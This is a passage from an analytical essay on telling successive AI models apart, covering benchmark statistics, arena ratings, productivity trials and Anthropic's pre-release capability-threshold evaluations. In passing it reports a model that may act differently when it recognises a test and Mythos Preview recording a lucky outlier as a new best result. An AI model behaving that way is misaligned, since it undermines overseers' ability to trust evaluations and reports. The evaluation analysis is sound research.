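Hiding the reasoning text cut the error for these models to 3.37, although with so few models the drop was not significant (p = .16). Averaging the predictions of three judges reduced the error for the whole group from 3.97 to 2.75. Neither change came close to eliminating the error, so the unfamiliar reasoning text was not the only cause. The calibration probably contributed too. It reflected how strong and weak models of late 2024 wrote, and a reasoning model reaches a correct answer by trying things, doubting them and going back, which may have been a sign of difficulty in an older model.

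The method is therefore least trustworthy for a model that works in a new way, which is also when the real improvement may be largest. The researchers' usual check would not detect this problem. They chose each judge by leaving out one earlier model at a time and predicting its ability from the rest, and success on those models is little evidence that the judge will work on a new kind. A tester may detect the problem by also running the new model on a few dozen harder items and comparing the result with the judge's prediction. If the two differ greatly, the judge needs recalibrating on models of the new kind. But the first such model has no others to serve as references, so a low estimate from its transcripts is poor evidence that it is weak and a poor basis for relaxing safeguards.

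Predictions can also fail without an obvious change in how models work. In mathematics, pairwise judging did worse than the baseline again in early 2026, with an error of 0.57 compared with the baseline's 0.41. Predictions also become less accurate when the references are old. In science, the error for early-2026 models was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

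### Items on which models disagree

A tester can look for items that only one model solves instead of reading transcripts from items that both solve. Many benchmark items are useless for this. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 406-item test on Indian financial regulation. All twelve models solved 143 of the items and all failed another 5. Those 148 items could not separate any pair of models, while a third of the items supplied 68.9% of the test's power to separate pairs.

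Dropping items that both models solve makes the gap between them look larger without strengthening the evidence. In the earlier example, a new model gained six items and lost two on a test of 200, a lead of two points. If the tester drops 150 items that both models solved, the lead becomes eight points, but the McNemar test still compares six with two and the p-value is still 0.29. Dropping the items helps because the tester can use the saved runs for repeats or new items.

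Dropping items can also narrow what a test covers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) removed items that all ten tested models solved, along with some others, and the models' ranking didn't change. But the number of questions on pragmatics and discourse fell by 80%, and no questions from the lowest school grade remained.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applies maximum discrepancy competition to language models. The method searches a large pool for the prompts on which two models' answers differ most, and people judge only those answers. Some comparisons still end in ties, because two very different answers can both be good. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) adapts the method to reward models, which score other models' answers during training. *DISCO*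 (2025) extends the principle from pairs to whole collections of models, keeping the items on which their answers diverge most. It proves that, under its assumptions, these items are the most informative about a model's overall accuracy.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses items to suit each model. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this method to medical questions. The software starts with a random item from a bank of known difficulties. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused item that is most informative at that estimate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites an adaptive system that needed up to 90% fewer items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report cost savings of 97–99% on several safety benchmarks.

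These savings shrink as the bank's items become too easy for new models. If a new AI model solves even the hardest items 90% of the time, no item provides more than 0.09 units of information under the one-parameter model. Estimating the new model's ability with a standard error of 0.25 would then take at least 178 items, compared with 64 if the bank had enough items that the AI model solved half the time.

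Someone also has to calibrate the item bank in advance, usually on older models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods of predicting a model's full score from at most 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. When they split the models at random into old and new, a simple regression on randomly chosen items cut the error by 37% compared with averaging those items. Selecting the items carefully added little. When the new models were the top performers, most methods did no better than the plain average.

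One method remained better than the average in both settings. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the old models' results, then corrects the total using its prediction errors on the items tested. Its gains were modest and shrank as the new models' lead over the old ones grew.

Tests can also record more than a pass or a fail. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) adds the length of a model's reasoning and needs fewer items for an accurate estimate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to answers, which can distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky one. In principle, both methods could separate models that solve every item. But the relation between reasoning length and ability may change from one generation to the next. The relation between text features and ability apparently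 did so in early 2025, when predictions for mathematics based on those features were even further off than the judge's.

### Writing harder items

If no task in a pool separates two models, someone has to write new ones. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that uses a language model to do this. Within a field such as history, GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the tested models can't see. One tested model answers the questions, and GPT-4 uses that model's scores to propose harder topics in the next round. After eight rounds, the system picks the topic with the best combination of difficulty, separation between models and novelty, meaning that the topic ranks models in a way existing tests wouldn't have predicted. It then writes a larger test on that topic. A run cost about $15.

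The system was much better at making questions harder than at separating models. In history, the best model's error rate rose from 10% on existing tests to 44%, but the average distance between a model's score and the group mean rose only from 3.1 to 4.2 points.

Rankings changed more. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, Henry Ford's system of mass production. OpenChat-3.5, an open model, rose from eighth to second. Gemini Pro evidently had a gap in its knowledge, but one topic is too little evidence to conclude that OpenChat-3.5 was better at economics overall.

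People can also write questions to be hard for a particular model. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, required writers to keep revising their questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of a checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This process may make a question harder for every model, or only for models that share Haiku's weaknesses.

*M-GATE* (2026) shows how misleading such items can be. It selected grammar questions that at least two of five models had answered wrongly. Some models scored near chance on these, but on ordinary grammatical errors the same models' answers had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 with the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 higher on the ordinary errors. A tester who saw only the selected questions would have thought the model could barely detect grammatical errors.

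### Why a gap needs fresh items

Selecting items by a model's past results biases the comparison, because those results are partly luck. Suppose two models both have a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 items. A developer keeps the 500 or so that the old model failed and gives them to the new one, which solves about 250. The old model's recorded score on these items is zero and the new model's is about 50%, though neither model is better. If the developer reran the old model on them, it would also score about 50%.

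A search over topics has the same problem. AutoBencher's eight rounds produce 40 topics with 50 questions each. If two equally good models each solve half the questions, the difference between their scores on one topic has a standard error of 10 points, so the new model's largest lead on any topic would typically be about 22 points by chance. Li and colleagues write a larger test on the chosen topic, so they can check whether the lead holds up on new questions if they exclude the original 50. If the true scores were 60% and 40%, about 95 new questions per model would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

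Rerunning the selected items removes the luck of individual attempts, but the result still depends on which items were selected. Two models with equal overall accuracy may each reliably answer some factual questions that the other can't. A search for questions that only the new model can answer will then find many, and the results will hold up in every rerun, even though the two models would score the same on new questions about the same subjects.

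Sometimes the difference between two models has little to do with the subject being tested. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a reasoning benchmark. Items that the same models tended to get right often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". If a new model simply says "Yes" more often than its predecessor, it will beat the old model on items whose answer is "Yes", including fresh ones. To expose this bias, the tester needs fresh items with a balanced mix of answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends analysing item-level results for this kind of bias and for effects of formatting and contamination.

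Keeping only the items that the old model fails also raises the share of faulty items. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and the old model fails all 30 along with 40 valid items. Faulty items make up 3% of the full benchmark but 43% of the items kept. A new model that had seen the answer key in training could then score 43% on the kept items, where the old model scored zero, without solving any valid item.

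## What users and voters notice

Most people judge a new model by using it. Their tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they tend to be ones people already know a model can do. Someone who has spent a year learning what to delegate to one model will delegate the same things to its successor, and both models will finish them. Willison had much the same experience during his weekend with Opus 4.5.

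Users may take weeks to notice that a new model is more reliable. Suppose the old model fails at one job in 20 and the new one fails at one in 100. Someone who delegates 20 jobs a week to the old model has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in a given week. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 280 jobs per model, by the formula for comparing separate samples. That is 14 weeks with each model, and by then the developer may have released another.

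### Verdicts that changed

First impressions of a model can change a lot. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke recalls that the reaction to GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 was very negative and that most people thought the model was weak. Three months later, he considered GPT-5 and its derivative GPT-5-Codex very strong at agentic work, in which a model uses tools in a loop. He had come to prefer GPT-5-Codex for agentic coding; it was slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, in his experience, solved more of the hard problems.

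Goedecke tests a model by giving it a task that he is also working on himself, because otherwise he can't tell whether the model's solution is any good. Testing this way takes a lot of work, and when he wrote he still hadn't decided whether to try Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1-Codex.

Part of his praise is for a later version, so his change of mind doesn't quite show that people had misjudged GPT-5. A programmer writing as sam b 1 gave better evidence less than a month after the release. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had almost never managed to test, debug and fix problems from start to finish in his company's code, and that GPT-5 usually could. That is close to a separating task, though the models came from rival developers and ran in different harnesses. Someone whose work included such problems could evidently see a difference early. In *AI #133*, Zvi blamed a botched rollout for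 giving many other people the wrong impression.

Alderson's opinion of Opus 4.5 rose over time, as Willison's had. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, he writes that he at first noticed "absolutely no difference" from Sonnet 4.5, then realised he was interrupting it much less. Opus could work for an hour or more before he had to stop it, and it completed complex database analyses that he would have had to supervise closely with Sonnet. It seemed to him that agents could now work about five times as long before going wrong.

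Alderson points out that benchmarks don't usually count how often a person has to step in. A user could do so by logging every correction and the working time between them. Without a log, the factor of five is an impression, and part of it may come from Alderson getting better at giving instructions.

Other users disagreed about the same model. One programmer noticed basically no change since August, while another, working on a million lines of TypeScript, called Opus 4.5 quite a step up from Sonnet 4.5. Both may be right about their own work. Such reports can show that a gap probably exists on some kind of task, especially when the user names something the old model repeatedly failed to do, but not how large the gap is across other people's work. Users who report no difference may only have tried easy tasks.

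Goedecke also suggests that people may stop noticing improvements once a model knows more than they do, which would help explain the sense that progress has stalled. He would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s and to a modern one, so without ratings he couldn't tell that the modern one was far stronger. The argument works best for conversation, where the user has to judge the quality of the answer. But a weak chess player can still see which of two programs wins when they play each other, and a programmer can often see whether the finished software works.

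### A start-up that saw almost no gain

In spring 2025, a founder of ZeroPath, a start-up that uses AI to find security flaws in software, reported that recent models had barely helped. The company had its own benchmark, and its software had the demanding task of navigating a large codebase, inferring how the application was supposed to be secure, and finding where that security failed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the results immediately when it replaced GPT-4o. After that, the founder saw a small gain from the next version, which users called 3.6, and a smaller one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference, although public benchmark scores kept rising. Founders of other AI start-ups described the same experience. The post suggested that developers might be cheating on benchmarks, or that benchmarks had stopped tracking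 usefulness.

Some replies defended the benchmarks. The search company Kagi tests models on questions that it keeps private, and its scores had risen from 43.55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 53.23% for 3.7. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both percentages fit a test of 62 questions, on which the gain would be six questions. By the exact McNemar test, a gain of six is significant only if the newer model also solved every question that the older one had. Another reply objected that short, self-contained puzzles were what the founder agreed models had become better at.

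Other replies questioned ZeroPath's test. The company had built its software around earlier models, which might have given those models an advantage, and OpenAI's reasoning models seemed to need a very different harness. A person working on the same security problem had also seen little benefit from the reasoning models, but couldn't tell whether they lacked the capability or it wasn't being elicited. The task may also have been too hard for all the models, which would have hidden differences between them. The founder later softened the post, saying that 3.7 was better but underwhelming.

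After Opus 4.5 came out, someone asked whether anything had changed, and a reply apparently from the founder said that things were completely different and that the flaws ZeroPath was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models were "crazy". This fits the idea that the task was too hard for the models of early 2025. The founder could still have been right about those models, which may have improved at puzzles without getting much better at this job.

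ZeroPath's later testing shows how much scores depend on the prompt. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, used 435 functions with known flaws, each paired with its repaired version. A model got credit for a pair only if it reported a flaw in the original and none in the repaired version. GPT-4 had scored 12.94% in an earlier study. With a prompt that asked for no justification, Opus 4.6 scored 13.6%, only about three more pairs than GPT-4. When it had to justify each finding at length and consult a second AI agent, it scored 23.2%.

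The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because GPT-4 only had to answer yes or no, while Opus had to list flaws. Even the best result was below the 25% that random yes-or-no answers would score on average on this measure. But a tester who tried only the simplest prompt could have concluded that models had made almost no progress in two years.

Results on individual pairs also varied a lot between runs. With the second agent, Opus got 175 pairs right in at least one of three runs but only 49 in all three, although its total score moved by only about a point either way. If a user tried two models once each on a few known bugs, any difference would mostly be due to chance. Walker writes that Opus 4.6 seems better than any previous Anthropic model, but he didn't run its predecessor on this test.

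Comparing models fairly is even harder when they search for unknown bugs, because people fix what the first model finds. In *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026), ZeroPath contrasts the nearly 170 fixes its tool helped bring about in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, with the one minor bug that Claude Mythos later found there. But many of curl's bugs had already been fixed when Mythos searched it. At Mozilla, by contrast, Opus 4.6 found 22 security-sensitive bugs and Mythos, searching later, found 271. Differences in effort may explain part of that increase, though searching first, if anything, gave Opus the advantage.

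Known bugs allow a more controlled test. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that none of five other models found two flaws that Mythos had found without extremely revealing hints. Semgrep took both flaws from Anthropic's account of what Mythos had found, so the selection favours Mythos. Testing all six models on flaws that none of them had helped discover would be fairer.

### From votes to ratings

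Arena websites collect users' judgements under more controlled conditions. A visitor enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning the models' names, so launch publicity can't easily influence the vote.

The usual way to turn these votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

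This formula has the same form as the one-parameter model of test items, with a second AI model in place of the item. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every model's rating changes nothing. The fitted ratings are those that make the observed votes most probable.

A 20-point lead gives the higher-rated model a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.05)), or 52.9%. To detect it at the 5% level with 80% power, a tester needs

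n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.0288² ≈ 2,400

decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties. If a third of voters call a tie, the total rises to about 3,600. A person who compared the two models on 100 prompts would see the old one win at least as often as the new one nearly a third of the time.

Those figures assume that the two models face each other directly. If each instead faces a third model of about the same strength, the errors of both comparisons add up. Each model needs about 4,700 decisive votes, which makes the total roughly four times as large. A new model may therefore be on a leaderboard for some time before anyone can tell it from its predecessor.

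### What voters reward

Enough votes can measure voters' preference precisely, but the preferred model isn't necessarily more capable. Suppose a new model answers 90% of prompts correctly and its predecessor 80%, with independent mistakes. Only the new model is right on 18% of prompts, and only the old one on 8%. If voters always pick the correct answer when just one model is right, and otherwise choose at random, the new model wins 55% of the time, a lead that takes about 780 votes to detect. If they pick the lone correct answer only 60% of the time, its win rate falls to 51%, and detecting the lead takes almost 20,000 votes.

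Easy prompts dilute a gap in much the same way. If the new model wins 79% of the votes on the hardest tenth of prompts and half of the rest, its overall win rate is again 52.9%. About two dozen votes on the hard prompts would usually reveal the difference, and a random sample of 240 votes would include that many. Counting hard and easy prompts together requires 2,400. An arena can therefore detect such a gap with fewer votes by ranking models separately on hard prompts, as long as it classifies the prompts without looking at which model won.

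Voters may also reward a pleasant manner. The writer Thane Ruthenis (quoted in Willison, 2025) argues that a better personality can easily mislead people about how smart a model is, and guesses that this explains most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes long reports from web searches, impressed him at first because its summaries seemed dense and intelligent, but he later decided that most of the content was poor. This is one reader's experience, but an arena voter who reads two answers once would record only the first impression.

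Speed also affects preferences. Alderson found Gemini 2.5 Pro impressive but went back to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everyday questions because it answered much faster, even though he thought it probably wasn't as good.

Voters' preference for longer answers can create a rating lead or hide one. Suppose a successor is no more accurate than its predecessor but writes longer answers, and voters like the length enough to choose it 53% of the time. It will lead by about 20 rating points, and more votes will only make that lead look more certain. If the successor writes shorter answers instead, the same preference can cancel a real improvement.

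An analyst can try to remove the bias by adding length to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (R_A − R_B) × ln(10)/400 + β × (L_A − L_B),

where L is the length of each answer and β is how strongly voters favour length. Similar terms can cover headings, lists and other formatting. The adjusted ratings estimate who would win if the two answers had the same style. But a longer answer is sometimes longer because it covers a case that the other one missed, and the adjustment may then remove part of a real improvement. The model also assumes that length matters equally on every prompt, although a voter may want a long explanation of a legal problem and one line about a train time.

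Developers have a reason to train models to win votes. A Google DeepMind employee wrote in 2025 that his company tried to raise its scores on notable benchmarks. He said there was probably some overfitting, at Google and elsewhere, especially to the arena then run by the research group LMSYS. Such training can raise a successor's rating without improving anything but its ability to win votes.

Visual work is even harder to judge at a glance. Goedecke asks which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and the other adds spokes to the wheels. Alderson thinks a panel of designers ranking screenshots could measure the design ability he noticed in Gemini 3 Pro. The panel could judge taste well, but it would need more than screenshots to tell whether the websites worked.

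### Trials of working speed

A productivity trial measures what people get done rather than which answer they like. In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). Fortune reported that the developers had expected AI to speed them up, and according to Dubach, they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

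The trial measured how the AI tools available between February and June 2025 affected experienced developers working on code they knew well. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools weren't capable or useful in general, when its other research showed models completing tasks that take people one to two hours. The developers' mistaken belief is more relevant to the testimony above. If they could get even the direction of the effect wrong, their sense of a small difference between two models deserves little trust.

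METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The raw results suggested that AI now saved time. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considered the data unreliable for estimating the size of the effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

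Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks likely to benefit most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. The recorded times were also doubtful for developers who worked on something else while an agent was running.

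Both trials compared work with AI to work without it while the AI kept changing, so neither compared two models. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both came out between the start of the second trial and the end of November 2025. An average over several months can't show which model saved the time, and splitting the tasks by date would mix the effect of a new model with the effects of new harnesses and the developers' growing experience.

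The estimates are also too imprecise to separate successive models. For the returning developers, AI went from increasing task time by 19% to reducing it by 18%, so the time tasks took with AI, relative to without it, fell by about 31%. Even that change is only about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. If METR measured each of two models as precisely as it measured the effect of AI on the new recruits, the new model would have to cut the time per task by about 22% relative to its predecessor for METR to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reviewing and deciding take 60% of a developer's time, a model that halves the rest saves only 20%, just under the 22% needed.

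Asking people directly is quicker, but the answers are hard to check. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, a figure they gave from memory, and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

A trial could instead assign each task to either the old model or the new one. Developers would no longer have to work without AI, so fewer would refuse or hold back their best tasks. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments and fixed tasks like the one in its pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Such a trial could finish before the next release. But to detect a gain of 5 or 10%, it would still need many tasks, including some that the old model does badly.

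## How developers judge a new model before release

Anthropic and OpenAI have safety policies that set capability thresholds and require stricter safeguards for any model that crosses one. Under such a policy, a developer can in principle just show that a new model is still below the threshold, without comparing it to the old one.

### Why a failed test is reassuring

Developers usually show this with an upper bound, which is evidence that a model's capability does not exceed a stated level. The developer picks tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do and gives them to the new model, with enough elicitation for a fair attempt. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the capability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report that Anthropic published with the model, applies this reasoning to a suite of small research tasks. A model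 that couldn't do most of them would fall short of an entry-level researcher, so failure would be strong evidence that it couldn't replace one.

Once a model passes the suite, developers can no longer cite failure on the tasks as evidence that it lacks the dangerous capability. Passing doesn't prove that the model has the capability either, because AI research demands more than the tasks do. Any competent AI researcher can speed up a slow program, but a model that can do this may be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment or keep a project on course for a week.

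Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has the dangerous capability, and that 99% of models with the capability would pass the suite. If only 20% of models without it would pass, a failure lowers the probability to 0.14% and a pass raises it to about 35%. As models improve in general, more of those without the capability pass too. When 95% of them do, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 10.4%. A failure would still be informative, but very few models would fail.

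A test can put an upper limit on a model's capability even when it can't compare that model with its predecessor. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, experts used a model to help them write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical errors. Protocols averaged 8.4 critical errors with Opus 4 (two days allowed), 5.6 with Opus 4.5 (four days) and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 (three days). Groups with more time made fewer errors, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. But all three averages were far above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have been concerned.

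A failed test can also mislead if the tester didn't get the model's best performance. One of Anthropic's tasks is to speed up a kernel, a low-level routine for heavy calculations on a chip. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster, a level the model passed only in the experimental harness. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes any negative result weaker evidence.

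### The tests that Opus 4.6 passed

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had promised a written case for any model that crossed this threshold, explaining the main risks from the model pursuing unintended goals and how the company had reduced them.

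Anthropic tested for this ability with two suites of research tasks. Opus 4.6 crossed the thresholds on most of them, including one for speeding up the training of a small language model. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer helped to rule out the capability and planned to drop most of them. In the system card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still reported some scores for comparison:

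| Task | Level to reach (estimated human time) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup in the standard harness | 300× (40 hours) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Compiler for a new language, hard tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
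| Second suite, average score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.6 still fell short on the forecasting and compiler-writing tasks. But these failures are weak evidence that it is less capable than an entry-level researcher, because many entry-level researchers might also be unable to write a compiler that passes 90% of hard tests.

Opus 4.6 also missed an easier milestone. On 45 of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, it solved 21.24 on average, just below the threshold of 22.5. So it had passed most of the tests for replacing a researcher but failed one for ordinary software jobs that take a few hours. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this, since OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in most of the problems that its own model often failed.

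The scores barely distinguish Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.5. On the second suite, their scores differ by 0.008, and Opus 4.5 had already crossed the threshold. Opus 4.5 scored higher on the kernel, forecasting and compiler tasks, although Anthropic had reported marked improvements across the whole first suite. These findings can be consistent because Anthropic reports the best of 30 attempts for most of these tests, and the best score depends more on luck than the average does. Mythos Preview, however, scored higher than both models on every measure. Tasks without a maximum score could still show a large gap between models after they no longer worked as upper bounds, while Anthropic dropped the tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished recent generations.

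Cybersecurity tests had the same problem. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the hacking exercises in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current cyber benchmarks to track progress, and that its staff had seen abilities in the model that the benchmarks did not capture.

### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then asked the five who hadn't answered "unlikely" to clarify their answers. It says they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the final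 result as 0 out of 16.

That result was slightly wrong. Anthropic let METR see the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five people had never directly said that the model fell short. Fifteen people had actually put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

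Sixteen people are too few for a precise result. Even if all 16 had said no, up to 17% of the wider staff could have said yes, at 95% confidence. Five of the 16 originally said yes, which puts the share of the wider staff between about 11% and 59%. Both figures assume a random sample, but Anthropic selected the participants. It included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles as well as heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This was reasonable, but people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

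The answers weren't independent of the decision they were meant to inform. All the respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. They read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether Opus 4.6 required the next level of safeguards. In its key table, they answered questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this wording may have nudged people towards lower estimates. Anthropic also followed up only with those whose answers implied higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the count of worried staff but not raise it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.

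The survey's biggest weakness is its question. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher, they would all have answered "unlikely" and the result would have looked reassuring. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubts that staff can predict how much three months of better tools would improve a model they have barely used. In METR's own trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

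The question also doesn't cover everything that Anthropic worries about. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without any researcher losing their job, and every respondent who answered "unlikely" could still be correct.

The survey's written descriptions were more useful than its vote. Staff wrote that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, although it sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help. Nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the one from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and the group was far too small to measure a modest difference between two models when its answers varied that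 much.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. METR relied largely on its own tests and on evidence that a developer can't have before release, namely that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

### Measuring the pace of development

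Anthropic also changed what it was trying to measure. Under the February 2026 version of its policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, since a laboratory can also speed up by hiring people or buying more chips.

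Doubling everyone's productivity would not double progress, because Anthropic expects research effort to have diminishing returns. If progress rose with the square root of research output, staff would have to produce four times as much to double progress. This is why a median productivity gain of 100% in the Opus 4.6 survey did not count as crossing the threshold.

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plots its best models' scores over time, fits separate straight lines to the earlier and later models, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic reasons that AI can't have accelerated progress if progress hasn't accelerated, so the ratio gives it a new upper bound on AI's effect, at least while the ratio stays close to 1.

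The test failed with the first model Anthropic applied it to, Mythos Preview. With that model included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began, so the test could no longer rule out that progress had doubled. The estimate was uncertain because only a few models make up the trend and most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the gains to something other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with less confidence than before, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

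That conclusion depended mainly on staff's daily use of Mythos Preview. The executive responsible for the policy judged that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic published some of the failures behind this view. In one, the model had finished speeding up a program but then ran about 160 more experiments, many on unchanged code, and recorded a lucky outlier as a new best result. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that following up with respondents would have reduced these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but didn't do so this time.

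The slope test also lags. A new model's score reflects the research that produced it, and older models assisted with much of that research. Even if the new model doubled the pace of research on the day it was finished, its own score would be the same, and the effect would begin to appear only in its successors' scores. The test can also miss AI's contribution if research problems are getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty, because the slope then stays the same.

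Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The acceleration must be sustained, attributable to AI and twofold, and each condition makes the threshold harder to meet. Waiting to see whether acceleration lasts protects against false alarms but can take several releases. Deciding how much of the acceleration is due to AI requires estimating how fast the same laboratory would have moved without AI.

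The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), quoting Anthropic, describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the research threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objects that only days earlier METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, which Zvi considers reasonably close in capability. Although 1.9 is below 2, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a doubling, so Zvi is right to reject a confident finding that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

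### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic also published an index of who does its research. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is too large for moderate errors in the ratings to explain fully.

But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model might overrate its own work or that of a closely related model. If Anthropic also upgraded the rating model during those months, some of the rise could reflect a change in standard. Researchers could check for both problems by rating a random sample of projects from each month without seeing the model's ratings. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results.

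The index also doesn't measure the pace of progress. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would move 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be smaller if Claude leads mostly easy projects, or larger if it also speeds up the work that people lead.

### Clearing one model by comparing it with another

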